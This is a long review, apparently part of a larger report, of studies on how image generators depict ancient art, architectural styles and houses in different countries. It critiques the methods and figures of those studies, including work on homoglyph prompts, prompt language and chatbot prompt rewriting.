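The second probability is tiny for Nike's trainers, because no ancient or Renaissance artist gave the goddess branded shoes. Blue fire also points fairly clearly to Disney's character, although the model could have learned it from fan art or Halloween costumes instead of the film itself. The shell is much weaker evidence for Botticelli, because a wall painting from Pompeii shows Venus in a shell and many later artists used the motif. Artemis's Roman counterpart, Diana, often wears a crescent moon that looks like a pair of horns, and her sacred animal is the deer.

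The search method also makes a match likely. Artists have depicted Aphrodite so many times that a patient viewer could find a similar work for almost any new picture of her. The team describes a "clear bias towards modern representations", but gives no count of modern and ancient matches across the 3,860 images. Eighteen selected examples can't establish how often generators borrow from modern media. A fairer test would be to give several people a random sample of the images, together with possible sources and some decoys, and see whether they independently chose the same source.

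### Armour, palaces and ruined temples

Ross applied the same reasoning to armour and buildings in *Hellenistic Central Asia through the Eyes of GenAI* (The Digital Orientalist, 2024). He asked ChatGPT, then using DALL-E 3, for a picture of Euthydemus, a Greek king who ruled in Central Asia around 200 BCE. The king's armour has leather strips and a face on the chest, much like Alexander the Great's in the Alexander Mosaic from Pompeii. That mosaic illustrates a Wikipedia page on Alexander's wars, and Ross considers it "highly likely" that the mosaic or something similar was in the training data.

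The mosaic may well have been there, but leather strips and a Gorgon's face are common on ancient statues of commanders, so the armour could have come from many sources. Ross also dates the mosaic to 100–120 CE and concludes that it introduced a Roman bias. That date can't be right, because Vesuvius buried Pompeii in 79 CE. Scholars usually date the mosaic to around 100 BCE, and many believe it copies a Greek painting from close to Alexander's lifetime. If so, the armour in the AI image might be reasonably good evidence of what a Greek king wore.

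The palace behind Euthydemus is more simply explained by the prompt, which ChatGPT had rewritten to include a grand palace with "Hellenistic and Eastern architectural elements", along with soldiers, banners and mountains. Ross's picture of Ai Khanoum, a Greek city in what is now Afghanistan, shows several columned temples, which were also in its prompt. Ross rightly objects that the city's architecture combined columns with other supports. Its main temple had thick walls with stepped niches and looked more Mesopotamian than Greek. But the mistake was already in the prompt, so the picture doesn't show that DALL-E 3 would have made it unprompted.

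An image can sometimes be traced more easily to a broad class of sources than to any single one. *GenAI images of 'Roman Britain' as tools of reception* (2026) describes a small test of eight free generators, each given only the prompt "Roman Britain". Ruined temples recurred in the results, and one image showed two Roman soldiers patrolling beside a ruined building. The ruin beside these ancient soldiers most likely comes from photographs or paintings made long after the building fell down.

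### From resemblance to dependence

If a model's training data is public, researchers could search it for the suspected source, but finding it would show only that the model could have learned from it. To show that a picture depends on the source, they would have to remove the source from the training data and see what changes.

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, set out this test for groups of images, such as all the works in one artistic style. They compare a model trained on everything with one trained without group *k*, and score how well each accounts for a generated picture *x*:

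Influence of *k* on *x* = ELBO(*x*; full model) − ELBO(*x*; model without *k*)

The ELBO is a computable lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a picture. A clearly positive difference means that the group contributed. Retraining a model for every group takes a lot of computation, so *GUDA* makes a trained model "unlearn" the group instead. In tests on small photographs and on artistic styles, this identified the main contributing group more reliably than CLIP similarity did. Magnani and Clindaniel also relied on CLIP similarity, but even less directly, because they compared pictures with abstracts instead of with possible training pictures.

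*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead researchers, makes the removal exact. The method trains a separate add-on for each source and combines the add-ons when the model generates an image. Leaving one out produces exactly the image the model would have made if that add-on had never been trained. This works only for models built this way from the start, and it can't remove anything the shared base model had already learned, which could include the 1963 film.

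One source can also have the same effect as another. If a researcher removed all *Cleopatra* stills from the training data and the generated images stayed the same, the film might have shaped them anyway through posters, parodies and costumes. The test should therefore remove groups of related works as well as single works.

The reverse experiment adds training material. At the University of Zurich, the historian Felix Maier and the computational linguist Phillip Ströbel have trained an image generator on research literature and ancient sources, using an add-on whose strength they can adjust. Generating the same scene from the same random noise, first with the add-on at zero and then at full strength, would show what the new material contributed.

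Only the companies that make DALL-E 3 and Midjourney could run a full removal test on those models. But a university could train two small models on captioned pictures of the ancient world, one with images from films and games and one without, and count how many of each model's Cleopatras look like Elizabeth Taylor.

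## Named architectural styles: when the prompt does specify the building

An image generator's defaults can override an explicit request, even though a prompt that names an architectural style leaves much less to fill in than a prompt for "an art museum". In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) tested five generators on named styles and building parts, and judged fewer than half of the pictures accurate. When they asked for the two simpler kinds of Greek column top, the generators mostly drew the most ornate kind.

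### Thirty prompts and six hundred pictures

The five generators were Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 3, Microsoft Image Generator and Midjourney. Twenty prompts asked for "a building in the style of" a named style, from Byzantine to the Bauhaus. The other ten asked for a part or an ornament, such as a mansard roof, which has a steep lower slope and a shallower upper one. The researchers collected four pictures per prompt from each generator in January 2025. Two architectural historians marked every picture as accurate or inaccurate, using written criteria for doubtful cases, and settled disagreements by discussion.

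The paper reports 120 prompt-generator pairs, but 30 prompts and 5 generators make 150, which is also the total in its detailed results. The researchers may have confused this with the number of pictures per generator, which is 120. The total of 600 pictures is also four too high, because Firefly produced nothing for "pendentive", the curved triangle that joins a round dome to a square room.

Accuracy ranged from 32% for Microsoft's generator to 52% for Imagen 3, with a mean of 42%. The differences between generators were not statistically significant. How well known the style was mattered more:

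| How common the term is in architectural history | Prompts | Average number correct out of four | Sets with all four correct | Sets with none correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 15 | 2.05 | 41% | 35% |
| Intermediate | 10 | about 1.6 | 28% | 42% |
| Rare | 5 | 0.76 | 4% | 64% |

The paper doesn't give the intermediate average, but it follows from the other figures. The gap between common and rare terms is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers tried several other ways of grouping the prompts. The rare group consists largely of parts and ornaments, such as the Greek key pattern and the banded column. Egyptian Revival, a whole style in the same group, did comparatively well. Rare terms may therefore have scored badly partly because generators are worse at details than at buildings.

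The pictures in a set were usually all correct (31% of sets) or all wrong (42%). If each picture had an independent 42% chance of being right, those figures would be about 3% and 11%. Microsoft's generator got every picture wrong for 19 of the 30 prompts, but about 38 of its 44 pictures for the other eleven were accurate. Some prompts are easier than others, but the pattern means that trying again with the same words will often produce the same mistake.

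Magrill and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on a "default prototype" when its training covers a term poorly. Some failures fit this well, such as Firefly's pictures of egg-and-dart ornament (a row of carved ovals and points), which were wrong in much the same way each time. But the researchers also thought that the pictures for low-scoring prompts might vary more, on the whole, than those for high-scoring ones, which would suggest that the model often has no strong default for those prompts. The study did not measure this variety, so it can't show how many of the failures come from a default prototype.

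Some of the criteria are doubtful too. One dates Carolingian architecture to the early fourth century, under Constantine, although the style is named after Charlemagne's dynasty and belongs mainly to the eighth and ninth centuries. Another describes reticulated masonry as having grooves like worm tracks, which architects usually call vermiculated. "Reticulated" means net-like, so a generator could have lost the point for drawing the diamond-patterned stonework of ancient Rome. The description of a Doric capital puts its two parts in the wrong vertical order. These mistakes can't explain the low scores, because leaving out all three prompts would raise the mean to about 47% at most.

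### Corinthian leaves on Doric columns

A capital is the top of a column, and classical architecture has three famous kinds. A Doric capital is a plain round cushion under a square slab. An Ionic capital has large scrolls at the sides. A Corinthian capital is shaped like an upturned bell and covered in carved acanthus leaves. Five generators each made four pictures of each kind, for a total of 20 pictures per kind.

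| Capital requested | Correct pictures out of 20 | Score of an imaginary generator that always draws Corinthian |
|---|---|---|
| Doric | 1 | 0 |
| Ionic | 1 | 0 |
| Corinthian | 19 | 20 |

The last column shows why the 95% success rate for Corinthian capitals is weak evidence that the generators understood the word. A generator that ignored the name and always drew leaves would have scored slightly higher. The tested generators took some account of the name, since only about 60% of the Doric and Ionic pictures resembled Corinthian capitals, but the rest were mostly wrong in other ways. That 60% is below the 80% that Rassin and colleagues require for a default, though they meant their threshold for features that a prompt leaves open, and these prompts had ruled the leaves out.

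With only 20 pictures, one success is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%. But the contrast is very large and appeared in all five generators. The criteria describe the Doric capital upside down, but this is unlikely to explain the result, since the historians knew what one looks like and the Ionic capitals, which the criteria describe correctly, did just as badly.

Magrill and colleagues attribute the mistake to a general tendency to add too much ornament, which spoils a plain capital but not a leafy one. They saw the same tendency elsewhere in the set, in mansard roofs crowded with windows and Byzantine churches with too many arches and spires. They connect it with research showing that computer vision relies more on texture than on overall shape. But most of that research concerns programs that recognise objects in photographs, so it is only indirect evidence about programs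 that draw them.

The training pictures offer a simpler explanation. Roman builders favored the Corinthian order, later architects copied them, and photographers taking close-ups of capitals probably prefer ornate ones. If most pictures captioned "capital" show carved leaves, adding "Doric" to the prompt may not be enough to override that pattern. Captions could also be wrong. If enough websites label Corinthian columns as Ionic, a model trained on those captions would learn to draw leaves for "Ionic".

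Two easy tests would help separate these explanations. The first is to ask for "a column capital" without naming an order, which would show whether leaves are the default. The second is to describe the Doric shape without naming it. If the generator then draws a plain cushion and slab, it can make the shape but doesn't connect it with the word "Doric". If it still draws leaves, the default is strong enough to override a description. Teotia and colleagues found both outcomes with everyday objects.

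### Medieval buildings and their nineteenth-century copies

The generators also confused medieval architecture with its later revivals. A revival is a deliberate return to an older style, often for a building that the original period never had, such as a railway station. These are the main pairs:

| Original style | Later revival | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gothic, from the twelfth century to about 1500: pointed arches, stone rib vaults, large windows | Gothic Revival, mainly eighteenth and nineteenth centuries | The revival applies medieval forms to parliaments, colleges and houses, often with brick or iron |
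| Romanesque, roughly 1000 to 1200: round arches and thick walls | Richardsonian Romanesque, United States, from the 1870s | Rough-faced stone, short thick columns and an asymmetrical plan |
| Ancient Greek and Roman: columns, pediments and, in Rome, domes | Neoclassicism, from the mid-eighteenth century | Temple fronts on museums, banks and government buildings |

Magrill and colleagues describe a request for Gothic Revival that produced something closer to Flamboyant Gothic, a late medieval style named after the flame-like curves in its windows. The picture had very large windows, pointed finials and a lot of stone tracery. They concede that some revival churches also have these features, though usually in moderation. They don't count how often the confusion occurred.

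This mistake is hard to judge from one picture of a façade, because revival architects tried to make their buildings look medieval. The Palace of Westminster in London, mostly built in the nineteenth century, imitates English Gothic of the fifteenth and early sixteenth. The wording of the prompts also makes some confusion reasonable, since a Victorian church is a building "in the style of" High Gothic. But a medieval church isn't in the Gothic Revival style, so the Gothic Revival example is the more convincing error. A stricter test would mix the generated pictures with photographs of real buildings and ask historians to date them without seeing the prompts.

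An earlier study, *Generative AI and the History of Architecture* (Ploennigs and Berger, 2023), found similar confusions with a different method. The researchers had Midjourney draw 12 pictures in each of 30 styles, then used its "describe" feature, which turns a picture back into text, to collect four descriptions of each picture, or 1,440 in all. The descriptions often mixed up Gothic and Victorian, and frequently labelled ancient Roman buildings as Romanesque. Because Midjourney both drew and described the pictures, the errors could have come from either step.

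This confusion might help to explain why generated institutions look as they do. Many nineteenth-century museums, universities, courts and libraries have medieval or classical forms, and photographs of them are labelled with the institution's name and often the style. If a model doesn't distinguish originals from copies, it could learn one general "historic" look from cathedrals, temples and Victorian public buildings together. A prompt for an old institution would then produce that look, with candles or medieval vaulting that the nineteenth-century building never had.

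There is a little support for this. ArchDaily reported in 2022 that Midjourney neglected modernist buildings when prompted for "European architecture" and produced grand, roughly neoclassical streets. Neoclassicism was also among the more successful styles in the 2026 test. But a model could produce the skylit museum hall by copying photographs of such halls, without confusing any styles. The hypothesis is more useful for the gothic libraries, because medieval rooms and modern imitations look alike. If it is right, generators that separate Gothic from Gothic Revival more reliably should draw fewer medieval-looking libraries, but nobody seems to have tested this.

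### Mud brick and Swahili architecture in 2023

Ploennigs and Berger also looked beyond Europe and North America. They asked ChatGPT for the most important styles in different regions and kept 30. Each Midjourney prompt combined a style's name with an architect and a list of descriptive words, also from ChatGPT. In its descriptions, Midjourney named styles from Europe and English-speaking countries most reliably, followed by some Asian and African ones.

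Images for two of the African styles included things the prompt had not requested. For "Mud Brick", people appeared far more often than for other styles, and many of the buildings were ruined or unfinished. For "Swahili", a building tradition on the East African coast, the images often included cars and bikes. Damaged or deserted buildings were also much more common than for other styles, and some looked damaged by war, although the prompt included cheerful words such as "vibrant". The researchers give no counts for these patterns.

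They suspect that Midjourney's pictures of these places came largely from news stories and documentaries rather than architectural archives. That is plausible for the war damage, but other sources could have contributed. Kilwa and Gedi, two of the best-known historic Swahili towns, are ruins that tourists and archaeologists photograph, so a model could learn from holiday pictures to associate the word "Swahili" with broken walls. Mud brick is more a material than a style, as Ploennigs and Berger acknowledge, and photographs of it naturally show people making bricks and repairing walls.

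The prompts were weaker for these styles. ChatGPT named architects even for traditions whose builders are mostly anonymous, and Ploennigs and Berger gave its Swahili names the lowest of their four quality grades. A "Swahili" prompt could therefore name someone unconnected with Swahili buildings. This makes the comparison with Gothic or Art Deco less fair, though it doesn't explain the damage.

### Later tests outside the Western canon

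Magrill and colleagues chose mostly European and American styles and warn against applying their results to other styles. Later studies of non-Western architecture are smaller, and most use models from 2023 or 2024.

Pishahang and Badiei (2026), in *From Clay to Code*, tested Midjourney v6, DALL-E 3 and SDXL on the pigeon towers around Isfahan in Iran. These are round mud-brick towers with thousands of nesting holes, which farmers built to collect droppings as fertiliser. All three models produced the round shape and the rows of openings when the prompt described them. The researchers found Midjourney's tower recognisably Iranian, while DALL-E 3 made a generic adobe building and SDXL made something vaguely Middle Eastern that resembled a silo. Adding a photograph of real towers improved the proportions and surroundings but made the surfaces less irregular.

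The researchers' prompt included "an open desert landscape near Isfahan", so the desert in these pictures is not a default. Because the towers served farmland, the researchers had written part of the stereotype into the prompt. Midjourney drew fields once it was given the photograph. The generic adobe is better evidence of a default, since the prompt specified a traditional Iranian tower and described it in detail. The two researchers judged the pictures themselves, without a numerical score.

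In a second test, Wei, Liu and Jia used Midjourney v6 and SDXL to make more than 200 pictures of Juanqinzhai, a richly decorated eighteenth-century retreat in Beijing's Forbidden City. They checked the pictures against exact measurements from a detailed digital model of the building and found errors of between 6.5% and 40.6%. The rooms were too deep, the partitions were out of proportion and the ceiling elements were too small. The pictures also mixed in other styles and exaggerated the ornament, which suggests that the tendency to add too much ornament, seen in the leafy Doric capitals, is not limited to classical architecture.

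Other work reports similar results in less detail. *Words, Spaces and Generative AI* (Horvath, 2026) summarises a study by Tuğçe Çelik in which several generators drew traditional housing from Turkey, Japan and Mexico. The generators got the main shapes and materials right but simplified the layout and the customs behind it. In a virtual-reality project about Shanghai, *From remembering to shaping* (2026), a general-purpose model could not properly interpret "Shikumen-style", the local term for lane houses with stone-framed gateways. Pakdel, Moradi nasab and colleagues report in *Linguistic Structure Analysis of Prompts for Generating Iranian Architectural Facades* that Midjourney relies on courtyards, arches, geometric ornament and water to make a building look Iranian.

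Developers may be able to improve on this with different training data. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes a Chinese-English image model from ByteDance. The company wrote 350 prompts about Chinese culture, including architecture, and had professional designers rate the pictures. Its model beat the competitors in every category, and architecture was among its strongest. ByteDance had an advantage because it wrote the test and chose the competitors, but the result is believable because the developers set out to distinguish the Tang, Song, Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties instead of treating "ancient China" as one style. There seems to be no comparable independent test of named non-Western styles on the leading generators of late 2026.

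The closest study covers a single monument, the larger of the two Bamiyan Buddhas, which the Taliban destroyed in Afghanistan in 2001. In *HARF*, Arzomand, Kalganova and Rustell used OpenAI's Sora and Google's Gemini to reconstruct it. Their prompts included measured proportions, the conventions of the sculptural style and a list of things to avoid. Specialists found the results closer to the evidence than pictures from ordinary prompts, but none reached the highest standard. The head and the folds of the robe remained difficult. More detailed instructions could hardly have helped with the face, because it had worn away long before 2001 and no reliable record of it survives.

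## Houses and streets with and without a country in the prompt

If a prompt asks for "a house" without naming a country, image generators tend to draw houses like those in a few countries, especially the United States. When the prompt names a country, the pictures converge on a single image of that country. In one recent test, 99% of the Egyptian houses an image model drew had stone walls. Much of the research covers generators that companies have since replaced, so results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest.

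### How residents of 27 countries rated the pictures

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked people whether pictures generated by DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion looked like the places where they lived. The pictures covered ten common nouns: house, city, road, park, kitchen, beach, festival, wedding, dress and flag. The researchers used one prompt that named no country ("high definition image of a house") and another for a "typical" house in the participant's own country.

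Each of 540 people in 27 countries rated how closely 80 pictures resembled their surroundings, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). The researchers excluded anyone who failed trick questions, such as one that asked about apples but showed mangoes.

| Participants' country | Rating with no country in the prompt | Rating with their country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
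| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 |

When the prompt named no country, only the United States and India scored above 3. The houses show the American default most clearly. DALL-E 2's houses averaged 3.95 among participants in the United States and Canada, but 2.09 among participants elsewhere. But each participant saw only two DALL-E 2 houses from the prompt without a country, and two other houses might have produced a smaller gap.

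India's second place is harder to explain. The ratings correlated with a country's population (0.64) but not with its income per person, which may mean that the training data contain many pictures from populous countries. But India and the United States are the two most populous countries in the sample, so they could account for much of the correlation on their own. Japan, which has more people than any European country in the study, came second from last. Indian participants may also have given higher ratings in general. Comparing the two ratings from the same country avoids that problem.

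The average increase of 1.1 points probably exaggerates how much a country name helps with buildings, because "flag" is one of the ten nouns in the average. Without a country in the prompt, a generator will show almost everyone the wrong flag, and naming the country easily corrects this. If the flag's rating rose from 1 to 5, that would add 0.4 points to the average. The word "typical" appeared only in the prompts with a country, so it may also have contributed to the increase.

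Basu and colleagues approached residents of 88 countries but received enough answers from only 27. South Africa is the only African country among them; two people replied from Nigeria and three from Kenya. The ratings therefore can't show how the default looks to people in most poor countries.

### One image of a country

Participants rated the pictures one at a time, so a generator could score highly even if it drew nearly the same Japanese house every time. Detecting this repetition requires comparing many pictures from the same prompt.

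Rest of World's *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes* is based on 3,000 pictures generated with Midjourney in 2023, 100 for each of five subjects in each of six countries (China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States). They included 600 houses and 600 streets. *Journalists reveal major pitfalls of generative AI's stereotyped defaults* (Turk, 2023), an extract from the article, reports that most of the pictures of New Delhi's streets showed pollution and litter. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, told Rest of World that the generator was "flattening" phrases such as "a Nigerian house" into stereotypes. She added that even a stereotype that isn't negative reduces diversity.

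The project description on the Online Journalism Awards website gives counts for the people in the pictures but not for the buildings. The journalists made all the pictures available, so someone could count the roofs and road surfaces.

In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) made such counts for four openly available models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev. They used prompts such as "a photo of a house in Egypt" to generate 250 pictures for each combination of model, country and object, or 160,000 pictures across 16 countries and 10 objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered multiple-choice questions about each picture. In a check on 240 questions, its answers matched those of most human judges 86% of the time.

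Some of the defaults for houses are close to reality, while others are not:

| Country in the prompt | What the pictures show | Comparison with real houses |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Stone walls in 99% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures | Probably false, since modern houses mostly have concrete frames filled in with brick |
| Egypt | Almost only flat roofs | Close to reality |
| United Kingdom | Brick walls in 88% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures | Brick is the most common material, so at worst an exaggeration |
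| United States | Only grass around the house | Exaggerated, because many houses have paving or gravel |

The exact wall material is uncertain. Gemini could choose concrete, stone, metal, wood, glass, brick or "none of the above", which it rarely chose for houses. The list did not include plaster, so Gemini may have labelled some sand-coloured plaster as stone. Nearly all the walls must still look alike to produce a figure of 99%.

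To measure variety, the researchers used a score based on entropy:

D = (e^H − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

K is again the number of possible answers, and H is the entropy before normalisation, calculated with natural logarithms. e^H is the effective number of different answers. Like the score that Rassin and colleagues used, D runs from 0 for no variety to 1 for an even spread. For a question with six possible materials, a set with 99% stone and 1% brick scores only about 0.01.

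Across all ten objects, the generated images averaged 0.44, compared with 0.60 for real photographs from GeoDE, a collection to which people in many countries contributed. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the photographs used included none from India or the United States and very few houses from some other countries, including 20 from Egypt and 12 from China.

Gemini also rated the wealth shown in each picture from 1 to 5. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. The differences were smaller in FLUX.1's pictures because it made almost everything look polished.

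FLUX.1 also shows that naming a country does not always remove the general default. According to Basu and colleagues, it always drew houses with several storeys, a chimney, a porch and trees. A chimney would be odd on most houses in Indonesia or the Philippines. The researchers write that houses in India and Nigeria never had grass around them, but also that FLUX.1 always drew grass except in Egypt. These statements conflict, so the first presumably applies only to the three Stable Diffusion models.

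Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest model, scored highest (0.43) on a combined measure of variety in objects, backgrounds, wealth and physical condition, and FLUX.1 scored lowest (0.32). Some of the older model's variety may come from mistakes, because it also drew distorted stoves, but better image quality still did not bring more variety.

### Cobblestones behind a handbag

Naming a country in a prompt can change the scenery more than it changes the requested object. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) tested five models with prompts that named an object alone, in a region such as Europe, or in a country. It compared the results with real photographs, including those from GeoDE.

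Two of the models often showed bags outdoors on cobblestones when the prompt specified Europe, and more often showed a rural area when it specified Africa. Dogs were also more likely to appear outdoors when the prompt named a region. Some pictures of bags included the country's flag, and one model often left out the requested object and drew only a regional scene. Handbags look much the same in Europe and Africa, so the models presumably used the surroundings to indicate the location.

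When the prompt didn't name a place, the pictures were about equally similar to the photographs from every region. This doesn't necessarily contradict the American default that participants noticed in the 2023 ratings, because Hall and colleagues mostly tested portable or household objects, such as bags, toothbrushes and stoves, which reveal less about a country than a house, a wedding or a flag.

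Country names generally produced more varied pictures than region names. When the prompt used "Africa", almost all the cars were boxy off-road vehicles in rural or desert landscapes. When it named an individual African country, two of the models also drew ordinary saloon cars and more infrastructure, though rural settings were still the most common.

The results depended on which real photographs the generated images were compared with. Naming a region in the prompt reduced the scores for Africa in comparisons with photographs from GeoDE, but improved them in comparisons with photographs from DollarStreet, whose photographers deliberately visited poor and remote places. A stereotyped image can therefore score as realistic if the comparison photographs share its bias.

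Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*, measured objects and backgrounds separately. Their method had three steps:

1. A program found the object in each picture and traced its outline.
2. An image-recognition model converted the object and the background into separate lists of numbers.
3. The researchers compared generated objects with real objects, and generated backgrounds with real backgrounds.

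They measured diversity with coverage:

Coverage = real photographs with a similar generated picture ÷ all real photographs

A generated picture counts as similar to a real photograph if it lies within a certain distance of it, which depends on how close that photograph's nearest real neighbours are. Low coverage means the generator misses many of the things the real photographs show.

In an early latent diffusion model, differences between regions were 1.7 times as large for backgrounds as for objects. Coverage of backgrounds was twice as high for Southeast Asia, the best region, as for Africa, the worst. For objects, the best region scored only 1.2 times as high as the worst. Backgrounds for Africa rarely included paved streets or buildings, while those for Europe often had large, historic stone architecture. Objects were also stereotyped, and more than 90% of the cars in the generated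 images of Africa were dirty and rusty.

Replacing "bag in Europe" with "European bag" raised the average background coverage from 0.383 to 0.461 and the lowest regional score from 0.278 to 0.423, though the lowest-scoring region may not have been the same both times. The model may have applied "in Europe" to the setting and "European" to the bag.

The newer models in *GeoDiv* show similar patterns. On average, 77% of their pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those set in the United States had a paved one. Basu and colleagues stress that backgrounds varied much less than objects in the generated pictures, with scores of 0.31 and 0.44. Backgrounds also varied less in real photographs, with scores of 0.42 and 0.60. The generated pictures reached nearly three-quarters of the real score for both, so these averages don't show that the models were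 worse at varying backgrounds than objects.

### How one Greek letter changed a city

A prompt can also suggest a country without naming it. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single letters in prompts with homoglyphs, characters from another script that look the same or nearly the same. The Greek capital alpha, for example, looks like a Latin A, but computers store it under a different number.

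Researchers varied the first letter of the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" in DALL-E 2. With a Latin A, the model drew cities in various architectural styles. With the look-alike Greek alpha, it drew traditional Greek buildings, and two of the four pictures looked like Athens. With the Scandinavian letter Å, which isn't a true look-alike because of its ring, it drew waterside cities resembling Bergen or Trondheim.

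The researchers also replaced the B in "Big Ben in the rain" with a Cyrillic letter. DALL-E 2 then drew rainy places without the tower, apparently because it no longer recognised the name.

To measure the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers inserted characters into ten prompts about buildings and towns, such as "A small town". They made pictures with and without the character from the same random noise. Another model then scored how well each picture matched a version of the prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town":

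Relative bias = average of (score with the character − score without it) ÷ score without it

The Greek letter affected buildings more than people or other subjects, probably because ancient Greek architecture is so well known.

Struppek and colleagues trace the effect to the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion, the image model receives only the encoder's numbers, so it can respond to a Greek alpha only if those numbers differ. Three tests support the researchers' explanation:

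- The encoder grouped letters by script and linked them with related words. Greek letters, for instance, were much closer than Latin ones to words such as "Athens" and "Hellenic".
- The researchers calculated the difference between the numbers for a Latin letter and those for a Korean or Arabic one, and added it to an ordinary English prompt after encoding. The pictures took on Korean or Arabic features, although the prompt contained only Latin letters.
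- They retrained the encoder to treat five look-alikes as ordinary Latin letters, without changing the image model. Almost all of the effect disappeared, and the general quality of the pictures stayed about the same.

The retraining test is the most convincing because it changed only the encoder. The image model still had to be able to generate a Greek city, but the link between the letter and Greece came from the encoder. The encoder presumably learned this link from web captions, where Greek letters often appear beside pictures of Greece.

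An encoder trained on many languages showed no significant link between letters and cultures, but the researchers tested only its numerical output and did not generate pictures with it. The effect was weaker for most scripts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and it could disappear in long prompts. A chatbot that expands a short prompt would therefore probably weaken the effect, but no one seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading image generators of 2026.

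### Whole prompts in other languages

Many people write prompts in languages other than English. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) tested seven openly available models on prompts written in a language associated with one culture but specifying another, such as a Finnish prompt for a German person. The tests covered 14 languages and 171 cultural identities.

For each combination, they calculated

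SoS = similarity to pictures of the named culture − similarity to pictures from prompts in that language

A negative score means the picture followed the prompt's language more than its meaning. Six of the seven models had a negative average. The exception was AltDiffusion, which was trained on several languages. Even AltDiffusion mostly followed the language for prompts in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training did not explicitly include.

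Most of the prompts were about people, but the researchers repeated the test with "house" in seven languages. The scores for houses correlated closely with those for people (0.876). A prompt in Japanese for a German house could therefore produce a house that looks Japanese. The correlation does not show which features of the houses changed, and the researchers did not report counts of roofs or walls.

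The scenery also changed. Finnish prompts for people often produced snowy forests, and one Stable Diffusion model included trees in more than 68% of its pictures. When the researchers generated pictures from different stages of the text encoder in two models, the language generally had more influence at later stages. This fits the earlier evidence that the encoder plays a large part.

*When Cultures Meet* (2025), a study of pictures that combine people and landmarks from different cultures, also concludes that support for multiple languages "remains a bottleneck". There is little other evidence on buildings; the comparison of Portuguese and English prompts for librarians, for instance, covered only the people.

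Language-specific pictures are sometimes appropriate. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that a picture of the "house of the president" could reasonably depend on the prompt's language, while a picture of a medieval knight should not. The same could apply to an ordinary house if the user wants one from their own country, but language alone is an unreliable guide to which country that is. A Spanish prompt could come from Spain, Mexico or the United States.

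### Commercial generators in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence on commercial generators comes from the prompts that chatbots write rather than from counts of buildings. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4 in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026). They collected the DALL-E 3 results in January 2025 and the others in March and April 2026.

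They wrote 280 short English prompts, such as "a living room", on 14 topics, including housing and public spaces. They then made a version of each prompt for 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, bringing the total to 8,960. For each one, they collected the rewritten prompt.

The researchers measured how much adding a country changed the rewritten prompt by calculating the distance between the versions with and without it, using the same formula that Magnani and Clindaniel applied to Neanderthal pictures and abstracts. The distance was shortest for the United States, so the systems' default version of a scene was closest to their American version. English alone can't explain this, because the prompts for the United Kingdom, Australia and India were also in English. For Italy and Japan, the country and the language changed together, so the comparison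 can't separate their effects.

Urman and colleagues also found the second error. For non-Western countries, the systems used a small set of distinctive words across unrelated topics, and many of those words were recognisable stereotypes. The researchers measured this by averaging the share of a country's added vocabulary that was distinctive and the share of prompts that received at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. They argue that these shares indicate flattening only when both are high. But the average can reach 0.5 when one share is at its maximum and the other is zero, so the two are more informative separately.

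To find out whether the rewriting affected the pictures, the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts for only four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India) to two image models without a rewriting step. The rewritten prompts led to more stereotyped pictures, which shows that the rewriting can cause stereotyping, at least for these countries.

The main results combine all 14 topics, so they don't show how strong the American default is for houses. OpenAI has replaced GPT-Image-1.5 since the test. No audit seems to have counted roofs, walls or road surfaces in pictures from the newest commercial generators.

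### When a recognisable country is what the user wants

Drawing the most familiar version of a country may be the right choice. Someone who asks for a house in Japan probably wants other people to recognise it as Japanese. A plain block of flats in Osaka might be more representative, but many viewers wouldn't know where it was.

The 2023 ratings give this argument some support, because residents of every country gave higher ratings when the prompt asked for a "typical" example from their country. DALL-E 2's pictures averaged 4.14 in the United Kingdom and 4.18 in Mexico. Struppek and colleagues also suggest that people could use letters from their own non-Latin script to get pictures that reflect their culture instead of an American default. Urman and colleagues agree that a generator should draw different things for different countries.

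The familiar image suits a single picture better than a large set, as it did in seventeenth-century engravings. A geography textbook that illustrated Japan with thirty traditional wooden houses would give pupils a false idea of how people there live.

An image can also make a country recognisable without stereotyping every detail. A street in Lagos could have the city's yellow minibuses and a paved road, so recognisability does not explain why so many generated images of cars in Nigeria show them on dirt. A tourist might also recognise a place by its temples, while a resident might recognise it by its shop signs or electricity poles.

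None of these studies surveyed users about which kind of picture they wanted. Researchers could show people four pictures of typical houses and four pictures of different kinds of houses, and ask which set they would choose for a travel advertisement, a news article or a school textbook. The answers would probably depend on the purpose.

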